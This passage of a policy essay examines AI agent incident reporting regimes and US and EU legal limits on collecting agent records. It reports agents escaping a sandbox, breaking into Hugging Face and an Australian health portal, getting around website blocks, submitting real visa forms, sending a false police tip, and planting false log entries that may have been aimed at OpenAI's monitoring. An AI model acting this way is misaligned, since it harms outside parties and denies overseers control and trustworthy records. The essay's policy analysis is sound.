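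On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than California does. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that, under this guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent fall into a different category, because the agent is then the target rather than the source of the problem.

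### The Hugging Face break-in and California's threshold

OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, and at a hearing on 10 August a California official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the Office of Emergency Services does not regard SB 53 as requiring reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so three of the law's four reporting triggers clearly did not apply.

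The fourth is less clear. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so the exclusion does not apply, contrary to what KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. About two weeks after the hearing, METR reported that it had found false entries in some of the agents' records. If those entries were attempts to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, a lawyer could argue that the deception trigger applied.

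I doubt that argument would succeed, because the false entries METR found were small and obvious, and the law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk.

 The developer also makes the first judgement about all this, since officials normally have nothing to examine until it files a report.

That makes California's silence hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If the office has received no reports, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or companies may have decided theirs didn't qualify. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

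OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches may explain the difference. But the EU's rules don't require independent investigations of incidents, or require developers to share what they learned with other companies.

### Australia waited until September

During an internal evaluation in June 2026, an OpenAI model was looking up statistics about Australia. When websites blocked it, it found other routes and got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, a public site with figures on the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, during a review of what it calls misaligned model activity, and notified Australian officials on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 23 September, as ABC News' *'Extreme concern':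 OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports.

Albanese said the agent had accessed non-public files as well as public ones, and had written files to an internal server. He did not believe it had reached any personal information, though the investigation was still under way. OpenAI said the information was aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

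In the public traces, Transluce's scans showed agents trying to break into another Australian site, that of the Institute of Health and Welfare, without any sign of success. Someone who had only those scans would have concluded that the agents had tried and failed in Australia. OpenAI and the Australian government privately held the records with evidence of the successful intrusion.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. OpenAI replied that it had been checking the facts and what information the model had reached. At least 72 days passed between the activity and the notification. OpenAI discovered the activity in August, between 10 and 40 days before the notification. A 15-day deadline like California's might therefore have made no difference, but OpenAI would have missed a five-day deadline.

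### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic reported its own models' misbehaviour to the US government in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

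Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

| Case | When the agents acted | When the company noticed | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | About 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the break-in itself |
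| Australian portal | June | August | 10 September |
| US visa forms | May and August | By early October | 8 October |
| Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can't shorten that part of the delay, and may give the company a reason not to look too closely. Regulators could also require companies to search their logs at set intervals for signs that an agent has acted outside its task.

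None of these cases appears to meet California's threshold, but the visa applications probably fit the federal definition of a control incident, because the model acted outside the practice environment it was supposed to use. They did no serious damage, but a model that mistakes a live system for a practice one could do much more harm with a payment form or a hospital record.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

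GovAI published its brief on 18 September, between OpenAI's notice to Australia and Albanese's announcement. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover models that cause incidents in training, testing or internal use.
3. Have independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
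5. List the data that developers of frontier models have to keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

The third and fifth measures would fill gaps that the Hugging Face case exposed. METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded, and a customer's logs might have expired before anyone asked for them. Both measures would cost money but raise few questions of principle. It is harder to decide how to treat near misses, internal use and safe harbours.

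#### Near misses

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it caused or could have caused harm. The federal guidance also calls for reports of near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The case for including near misses is that they happen more often than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses before anybody gets hurt.

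OpenAI had its first alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when its staff found agents using an unauthorised message board. A report that day could have prompted an outsider to ask why the tests were continuing. But a 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 12 July, the second day of the attack. Near-miss reports would need a deadline of a few days to be much use as warnings.

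One objection to near-miss reports is that regulators would receive too many to handle. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its safeguards block a forbidden action in one of every 5,000. If every blocked action counted as a near miss, that company alone would send 200 reports a day, most of them describing a safeguard that worked properly.

A better rule might separate blocked attempts from failures. If an agent got past a safeguard the company relied on, and only luck or a later safeguard prevented harm, the company would report the event individually. It would report blocked attempts as monthly totals. OpenAI's message board would clearly require an individual report, because the company had meant to keep those agents apart. A sudden rise in the monthly totals might show that a new model tests its limits more often.

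#### Internal use

All four cases in the table above came from companies' own tests. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law limited to products on sale would not have covered them.

Companies deliberately try to make models misbehave in tests, and they reasonably object that having to report every time they succeed would punish those that test most thoroughly. This is presumably why California excludes tests designed to provoke deception. But an exclusion for testing makes sense only while the effects stay inside the test. Once an agent reaches another company's server or a live government form, it involves people who have not agreed to take part, and the purpose of the test makes no difference to them.

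Cases are harder when an agent damages only the developer's own systems. Outsiders would have good reason to know if an agent disabled the monitoring that the company uses to control its other agents, but much less reason to know if it deleted a few test files. The federal definition handles this fairly well because it depends on whether the agent compromised the operator's controls, not on whether it was in a test.

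#### Safe harbours

A candid report may describe which safeguard failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer points out that such details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to become evidence will probably have lawyers write it, and they will leave out as much as they can.

The Trump administration has moved towards protecting companies that report incidents. In October the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification. But at a meeting on 12 November, according to an unnamed official, they urged agencies to limit penalties for at least the next 12 months, because the old enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information (金融界, *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件*, 2026).

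A presidential memo gives agencies 12 months to find ways to reduce the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report weaknesses or incidents, as 정 (2026) reported on 8 December in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*. The memo also covers incidents that the law doesn't require them to disclose. Companies would still be responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

A safe harbour could let a company be careless, report the result and escape the consequences. Hugging Face did nothing to bring the July attack on itself, and a rule that stopped it from seeking compensation would leave it to bear its own losses for the sake of better statistics. A narrower safe harbour could bar regulators from using the report itself to impose a fine, while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. Protection could also depend on how quickly a company reports. OpenAI would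 then have qualified by reporting its first alert in June, but not by reporting in late July, after two alerts and a break-in.

### What 23 experts want in a report

An investigator would learn from California's short report that something had happened, but little about how. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an agent incident should contain. They focused mainly on attacks against agents, but they think much of the same description could be used when the agent itself causes the incident.

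An ordinary AI system may fail in a single answer. An agent usually fails over a series of steps, so the experts want a record of the whole path:

- **What the agent had in front of it.** This includes its messages, its written reasoning, the data it read or changed, and where that data came from.
- **What it was allowed to do and what it did.** The report should compare the agent's permitted independence and tools with those it actually used. An agent with permission to send email may never have sent any.
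- **Who set it going.** If a person instructed one agent and that agent instructed another, the report should show every link, and whose permissions each agent was using.
- **Which other agents took part.** It should describe how the agents were supposed to work together, how they did so in practice and what they sent one another.

In the Lisbon booking, the second item would show whether the agent could have spent more than £180, and the third would show whether the office manager had authorised it to spend more. The airline's records could not show either of these things.

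Once the EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will have to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. However, the law doesn't say which details of an agent's tools, memory or instructions the logs must contain. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants something in an agent's memory that takes effect much later.

A report this detailed would be dangerous if it leaked. The experts' list includes authentication tokens, which let an agent into other systems. An investigator needs to know which token the agent used, but anyone who stole a report containing a working token could use it to enter those systems. The company should cancel the tokens before filing the report, or identify them without copying them.

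Pustozerova and colleagues also worry that people could exploit the reporting system. An attacker who knows what reports record could design an attack that leaves no trace in them, or have a compromised agent alter the logs. Someone might attack a company to force it to disclose secrets in its report. Agents that companies use to write or analyse reports could also become targets.

Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a regulator publishes a category's total only once it contains five reports. A company could try to find out whether a rival has had a certain kind of incident by filing four false reports in that category. If the total then appears, somebody else must have filed at least one report. Regulators could make this harder by checking who files reports and adding small random changes to published totals, though the changes would make the statistics less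 exact.

The paper suggests giving different readers different versions of an incident report. The public might get broad categories with no free text, while investigators and courts could see more. The company would keep the complete evidence and disclose only what each purpose required. This seems sensible, as long as the company can't decide alone what an investigator needs.

### Incident databases are not counts

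Several organisations maintain public lists of AI incidents, but these lists are a poor measure of how often agents go wrong, if only because their definitions differ. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. AIAAIC includes only events that have become public. The visa applications could belong in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC but might not meet the OECD's definition.

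Repeated failures are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring fault should count as one incident or many, and nobody has settled the question. The 20 visa applications could be one incident, two (May and August) or 20. Most lists would treat the about 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents posted on wikis as a single event.

Machine-written incident lists add errors. The OECD's automated monitor recorded the German wiki events more than once and gave some entries the wrong year, so a chart of its data would show agent incidents in 2023 and 2024 that never happened.

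The lists also differ in length. A database kept in Vienna listed 30 agent incidents since 2022, while METR's collection had 44 by June 2026, many of them from METR's own tests. Each list has its own rules for what to include, so both numbers may be correct, but neither is an estimate of how many incidents occurred.

The number of incidents on a list depends on how many people notice, recognise and report them:

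listed incidents = N × d × a × r

Here N is the true number of incidents, d is the share that somebody detects, a is the share of detected incidents that are recognised as an agent's work, and r is the share of recognised incidents that reach the list. If there were 1,000 incidents and the shares were 40%, 25% and 20%, the list would have 20. If the share recognised doubled to 50% after a famous case, the list would grow to 40, although the number of incidents hadn't changed.

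The German wiki's moderator deleted the agents' posts, apparently as spam, and no database recorded them until researchers found them, which is an example of the middle step. Better software won't close the whole gap either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Incident databases are more useful for learning what kinds of failure occur than for measuring how often they occur. For example, one well-described case can show that agents may use a public wiki to communicate, which is worth knowing however often it happens.

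### Getting more people to report

For decades, aviation has dealt with under-reporting partly by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to fine them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations or accidents. The EU combines compulsory and voluntary reports and removes names from them. Pustozerova and colleagues see this as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of people who report.

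An AI version might send reports to a technical body such as NIST, while courts and regulators kept their own powers to investigate. It should also accept reports from individual engineers. A confidential channel would have given the OpenAI staff who handled the 27 June alert another place to report any concerns.

Incident counts are harder to interpret for AI agents than for aviation. A plane crash is hard to hide, and regulators know roughly how many flights there are, so they can calculate a rate. Nobody knows how many agents run in a year. If one company files ten reports and another files a hundred, the difference might only mean that the second runs more agents or monitors them better. If regulators published a ranking of companies by number of reports, every company would have a reason to monitor its agents less carefully.

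Cybersecurity rules can require organisations to report an incident before they have finished checking the facts, which OpenAI said it was still doing. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, important organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The early warning can be incomplete, and the organisation can correct it later. On that schedule, Australia would have had a first warning in August or, at the latest, on 1 September, rather than on 10 September.

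Cybersecurity laws also commonly require the organisation that was attacked to report it. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both sent their findings to one office in July, its staff might have connected them sooner than the companies did. Reports from victims would also help regulators detect incidents that developers don't report.

Victims' reports matter most for agents that no large developer can observe. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for defining its scope by the cost and computing power of training a model. They argue that the risk depends more on how independently an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it. They also point to a University of Toronto experiment in which a computer worm, powered by models that anyone can run locally, changed its strategy as it spread. If somebody released such a worm, no developer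 would have logs to report from.

Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone involved in deploying a model, including the companies that build agents on it, and they want filing to be easy. A hosting company with two employees won't complete the experts' full list. It might complete a short form with the time, the network address and what happened, and an investigator could use those details to ask a larger company for the rest. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, similarly favour combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

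Voluntary reports alone would leave a large gap, because companies have less reason to send them the more they have to hide. The fraudster with the £5 server would never report himself. His hosting company might report him after a complaint from a bank, but only if its staff suspected that an agent was involved and knew where to send the report.

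## United States limits on collecting agent records

If nobody reports the fraudster, investigators can still demand records from the companies he uses. Suppose he rents his £5 server from an American cloud company, and his agents use an American model provider and write to pensioners in Florida. The type of record determines whether the FBI needs a judge's approval and how much it has to prove to get it.

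### Which order for which record

Most of the rules date from 1986, when Congress passed the Stored Communications Act and a law on pen registers (devices that record the numbers a telephone dials). That year, Congress also extended the Wiretap Act of 1968 to computer data.

| Record | Law | What investigators need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber and billing data | Stored Communications Act | A subpoena, usually without a judge | Name, payment card, sign-in times, IP address |
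| Other stored account records | Stored Communications Act | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation | The server's past connections, tokens used |
| Future connection records | Pen-register law | A court order, which the judge must grant if a government lawyer certifies relevance | Addresses the server contacts over the next 60 days |
| Stored content | Stored Communications Act | In practice, a warrant | Prompts, replies, files |
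| Live content | Wiretap Act | A wiretap order | Each new prompt as the server sends it |

To get a warrant, investigators must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and must specify what they want to obtain. The 1986 Act allows orders that require less proof for some content, including messages more than 180 days old. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that investigators need a warrant to obtain emails, and the Justice Department and the large technology companies have generally followed that rule since.

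A wiretap order is harder to get because investigators must also show that ordinary methods have failed, or would probably fail or be too dangerous. The order lasts up to 30 days, and investigators must avoid recording unrelated conversations.

The FBI would probably start with a subpoena to the cloud company for the fraudster's name and payment details, then get a court order for any records of his server's connections. If these records led to a model provider, the FBI could immediately send it a preservation letter, which doesn't require a judge's approval. The provider would then have to keep its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the FBI asked again. That would give the FBI time to get a warrant even if the provider normally deleted its logs after 30 days.

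A preservation letter can't save prompts that the provider never stored. If the fraudster had a no-retention contract, investigators might need a wiretap order to capture his prompts as they arrived.

The Wiretap Act lets investigators monitor an intruder on a hacked computer without a wiretap order if the computer's owner allows it. Hugging Face could therefore have let the FBI monitor the agents inside its systems in July.

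### An agent's log under a 1986 law

Suppose the model provider's log has this entry: 14:02, account 381, web search, "widows over 75 in Tampa", 612 tokens. The law defines content as information about the substance or meaning of a communication, so the search words are content, but the time, account and number of tokens are not.

The words "web search" are harder to classify. They describe what the agent did, much as a phone record shows that someone made a call, but they are also part of the model's message to the software. An alert from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is also hard to classify. It contains no prompts, but a category such as "fraud" reveals something about their meaning, so a court might treat the alert as content.

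It is also unclear whether the Act covers model providers. It applies to services that let people send messages, and to services that store or process data for the public. A model provider seems to fit the second group, because it processes its customers' text. But the Act protects content in this group only if the service holds it solely to provide storage or processing, and has no permission to use it for anything else. A chatbot company that trains its models on customers' conversations might fall outside this protection. If a company keeps prompts for 30 days to check for abuse, there are arguments both for and against the protection applying.

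If the protection didn't apply, prosecutors could try to get prompts with a subpoena, and the company could hand them over voluntarily. The customer would then have to rely on the Constitution. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant for content, but a company policy is weaker protection than a law.

Investigators can get records from most websites more easily. The Act generally doesn't protect an airline's booking records, for example, because the airline is a party to the booking and isn't carrying messages between other people. Investigators can get those records with a subpoena, or the airline can hand them over voluntarily. A site that carries private messages between its users has to follow the Act for those messages.

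### The third-party rule and *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant for a search in a criminal investigation. For decades it gave little protection to records that companies held. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Court applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers a person dials.

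*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a company. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records, which showed his approximate position about 101 times a day. The Court ruled that this was a search, reasoning that the records were far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers and that people who carry a phone don't really choose to share their movements. The ruling covered seven days or more of records and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

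The Supreme Court dealt with a shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. A man had stolen $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. With a warrant, police asked Google about every phone within 150 metres of the building during one hour. Google first gave them locations for 19 users without names, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

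The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. Google's records were more precise than those in *Carpenter*, placing a phone within about 20 metres about every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of data revealed little, but the majority replied that one visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service, but the majority answered that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires some such choice.

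The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and left that to the appeals court. Justice Gorsuch agreed there had been a search, but his reason was that the location history was Chatrie's own property, like a diary. Justice Alito, dissenting, stressed that the period was short, the credit union was a public place and Chatrie had opted in.

### Do records of a person's agents need a warrant?

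The best argument for requiring a warrant is that an agent's history may contain its user's letters, medical questions and bank balance. The majority in *Chatrie* wrote that people reasonably regard emails, documents and calendars as their own even when Google stores them. Many prompts are similar, and an agent may also read its user's emails and calendar.

In a post for TeachPrivacy (2026), privacy law professor Daniel Solove draws three limits on the third-party doctrine from the ruling. The doctrine might not apply to an exhaustive record of someone's life, to data from a service that is indispensable to daily life, or to data that people regard as their own. A personal agent's prompts fit the third description well, and may also fit the first if the agent handles most of its user's errands.

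Jeong and colleagues recovered much of what users had asked research agents without seeing any content, by using the names of the sites the agents visited and the timing of the visits. A judge who had read that study might doubt that several months of connection records were much like a list of dialled numbers.

The government would probably reply that both location cases concerned people's movements, which an agent's records may not show. An agent also opens many pages that its user never chose, so a list of those pages reveals less about the user than her own browsing history would. When a small firm's agent reorders printer paper, the records look much like the cheques in *Miller*, which the Court has not overruled. Gorsuch asked why location data is not "truly shared" with Google when bank records are shared with a bank. The majority gave two reasons, but neither settles how the Court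 would treat an agent's records.

The government could also argue that most people manage without an agent. This argument is weaker after *Chatrie*, because the majority refused to make protection depend on how many people use a service. The majority also held that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what officers find. A court could therefore require a warrant for a personal agent's prompts even if most of them were about routine purchases. It would be much less likely to require one for the name on an account or the number of tokens the account used in a month. Long-term connection records fall between these, and courts could reasonably disagree about them.

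Investigators may not know which account they want. After the requests to the Department of Education, for example, they might ask a model provider for every account whose agents had opened the department's site on 17 June. This would resemble the search in *Chatrie*, because it would begin with the records of many innocent people. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid warrant for a location search like that one. The *Chatrie* ruling may also affect warrants for everyone who typed a certain search term.

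Justice Jackson objected to the *Chatrie* warrant because, after the first step, the police decided whose movements and names to request without going back to the magistrate. To prevent this in searches of agent records, a judge could approve each step, so that investigators would see names only after showing why those accounts were suspicious.

The government still could not use warrants to count agents, because a statistician who wanted every provider's logs could not show probable cause to suspect anyone of a crime.

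Warrants may also protect people less than they appear to. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, with a median review time of three minutes. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, because courts can admit evidence if police relied on a faulty warrant in good faith.

Companies can sometimes protect users more effectively by not holding their data. In July 2025 Google moved users' location histories onto their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer this kind of warrant. A model provider that stored prompts only on its customers' systems would also have little to hand over.

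### Section 702 and foreign operators

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let intelligence agencies collect communications from US companies without a court order for each target. The targets must be foreigners whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and the purpose must be to gather foreign intelligence.

Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collected. A special court reviewed the rules, and the government could then order companies to help. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year this way.

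The programme could be very useful for monitoring foreign operators, because many agents use models in the United States. An agency that suspected a foreign government's hackers could order an American model provider to hand over the prompts their agents sent, if the law covered that provider. The agency could not demand everyone's agent logs. It would also need some reason to believe that the operator was a foreigner abroad, but investigators often don't know who is running an agent or from where.

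Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit*. One expanded the definition of companies that must help the government to include service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The surveillance court had ruled that the old definition didn't cover one unnamed company, which press reports identified as a data centre. The change is therefore widely thought to cover data centre owners, who may know little about their tenants' programs but control the building and its cables. Encryption could still prevent an agency from reading what it collected there.

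Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire, and that companies must still obey them. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that the orders expire on 17 March 2027.

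After that, agencies would generally need a separate order for each target, and probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or working for one. A foreign government's hackers could meet that test, but an ordinary fraud gang probably would not.

In November the heads of US intelligence and the attorney general asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. One Senate bill would require a warrant and narrow the definition of which companies must help, which might exclude data centres again. A House bill would extend Section 702 unchanged.

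### Buying network data

The government can also buy records. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a communications company may give to the government, but it generally lets the company sell a private buyer, such as a data broker, records that don't include the content of communications. An agency can then buy these records from the broker without a warrant or subpoena, although other privacy laws restrict some of these sales.

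In a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the National Security Agency confirmed that it bought flow records, including records of connections entirely within the United States, but said it did not buy the content of communications. An agency could use purchased flow records to see which addresses contact a model provider and how often. The records might also include traffic between data centres. However, they have the same weaknesses as other flow records, and an agency would normally need a subpoena to find out whose address it was.

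*Chatrie* doesn't settle whether these purchases are lawful, because the police in that case used a warrant to force Google to hand over its data. Supporters of the purchases argue that an agency should be able to buy what any company can buy, while opponents object that the need for a warrant would then depend on whether a broker happens to sell the same information.

The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban many government purchases of Americans' data from brokers, but the Senate did not. The issue has since become part of the debate over renewing Section 702. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) quotes Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute, who finds it "incomprehensible" that Congress might renew the law without banning such purchases.

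### Private companies that hack for the government

A White House memorandum of 12 August 2026 allows approved companies to break into the computers of foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) defines a cyber-surveillance operation as entering a system without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information without being detected. The programme also covers operations that disrupt or destroy systems.

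Companies may not choose targets and attack them on their own. The law firm Wiley Rein stresses in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* that the memorandum does not authorise private "hack back". A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. It then proposes an operation, which officials from both departments must review and approve in writing. They cannot approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury.

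If the fraudster belonged to a foreign gang and rented his server abroad, an approved company might be able to copy his agents' logs directly from the server, without needing the cooperation of the hosting company or the model provider. This would be especially useful against agents that run open-weight models.

But an American cloud company hosts his server. A company that finds it has unintentionally entered a system in the United States, or one under an American's control, must stop, limit what it keeps and tell the government. Operations aimed at Americans need whatever court approval the law requires. An ordinary warrant would therefore usually be the better tool for agents on American servers.

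The programme could also lead officials to intrude into another state's systems when they believe they are targeting criminals. Officials must assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows that it is. AI agents make this assumption riskier, because investigators may have little evidence of who is running them.

CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the programme works. Officials had 60 days to write operating procedures, and part of the guidance is classified.

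Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, makes a distinction in an article for the think tank CEPA that would suit agents well. A company hosting a dangerous agent could suspend it or revoke its access within limits the government had set in advance, but would still need the government's approval to enter somebody else's systems.

### What a regulator can ask for

A regulator usually needs different information from a detective. It may want to know how many agent sessions a company runs, how long it keeps logs or how many alerts reach its staff. The company can provide this information without naming a customer, and the regulator normally doesn't need a warrant to request it.

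The federal government needs authority from Congress to collect agent records from companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The FTC could probably ask agent companies similar questions, but a federal agency normally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI agents risks losing in court, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

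The Fourth Amendment applies to regulators too, but less strictly. Under a 1950 ruling, a regulator can demand business records if it has authority to investigate, its request is clear and the records are reasonably relevant. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to keep customer records and report large cash transactions. That ruling is a helpful precedent for requiring cloud companies to check their customers.

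Demands for lists of customers are riskier. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because it gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. The Court allows surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but has not included cloud computing or AI.

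New York City ordered Airbnb and a competitor to send it monthly data on their hosts, and in 2019 a federal judge blocked the order as probably unconstitutional. A requirement to report everyone who runs an agent each month could fail for the same reason, though a requirement to report only the total number of them would be much easier to defend.

Companies can also object that a reporting requirement forces them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A rule that made companies report a count of agent sessions should be easier to defend than one that made them publicly classify their agents as "deceptive" or "manipulative", because a count is a fact about the company's business.

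Trade secret law limits what the government can publish more than what it can collect. A company's monitoring methods, or even its number of sessions, could be valuable to a competitor. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can face prosecution, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from mandatory disclosure. If the government promised secrecy and then published a trade secret, it might owe the company compensation.

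A regulator could lose these advantages by using companies to look for criminals. If a rule required a model provider to search its customers' prompts for evidence of crimes, a court might treat the search as the government's own and apply the Fourth Amendment in full. A rule that required companies to check the logs of their own test agents for escapes would avoid most of this problem, because those logs don't belong to customers.

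### Why companies can't simply share their logs

If the Stored Communications Act covers a model provider, the provider generally can't give customers' prompts to anyone, or their account records to the government, without a legal order, even if it wants to help. It can disclose them without an order if the customer consents, if it needs to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The Congressional Research Service notes that a customer can sue over an improper disclosure.

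Under these rules, if a customer's agents broke into another business, the model provider could give the victim the customer's name but might need a subpoena before giving it to the FBI. A 2015 cybersecurity law made it easier to share technical signs of an attack with the government, but Congress let it lapse in 2025 and revived it for only a few months at a time.

The White House demanded in October that AI companies report incidents, but a presidential statement can't override the Act. OpenAI could share logs of its own test agents after the Hugging Face break-in because the logs weren't a customer's communications. Companies can also generally share totals, such as the number of agent sessions in a month, if the figures don't reveal anything about a particular customer.

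## European and British limits, and records held abroad

American investigators can usually get connection records more easily than messages. The difference is smaller in the European Union, because the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considers that a full set of connection records can reveal as much about people as their messages. A European government therefore needs a strong reason both to make companies store these records and to look at them.

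### When an agent's records are personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable living person, even if the record doesn't include a name. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing internet address could be personal data for a website, because German law gave the site's owner a way to learn the visitor's name through the internet provider.

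The log of the Lisbon booking is personal data because it names a passenger. The log of an agent that orders screws for a factory probably isn't, unless it shows which employee approved the order. The fraudster's logs contain personal data about both him and the pensioners.

A model provider could replace customers' names with random codes before it sends records to a regulator. The Court ruled in 2025 that such records may be personal data for the company that can reverse the codes but not for a recipient that can't. A regulator with the power to demand the key to the codes would struggle to argue that it couldn't identify the customers.

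EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but clarify when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position.

The GDPR allows a government to monitor agents if a law authorises it and the scheme meets certain conditions. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many agent sessions small firms run each month:

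- **Necessity** means that the regulator can't collect more than it needs. Monthly totals would answer its question, so it couldn't demand prompts.
- **Proportionality** means that the benefit must justify the intrusion, even if no gentler method exists.
- **Purpose limitation** means that the regulator couldn't later give the records to the tax office to look for undeclared income, unless another law specifically allowed it.

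The GDPR is more lenient towards statistics, provided the results don't identify anybody. Police work falls under a separate directive with similar principles.

### Confidential communications

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects communications and traffic data, including the addresses, times and volumes in a flow record. Internet providers must delete or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry a communication or bill the customer. Governments can make exceptions only for certain purposes, such as national security and fighting crime. Counting agents isn't one of these purposes, though a provider could still supply anonymous totals.

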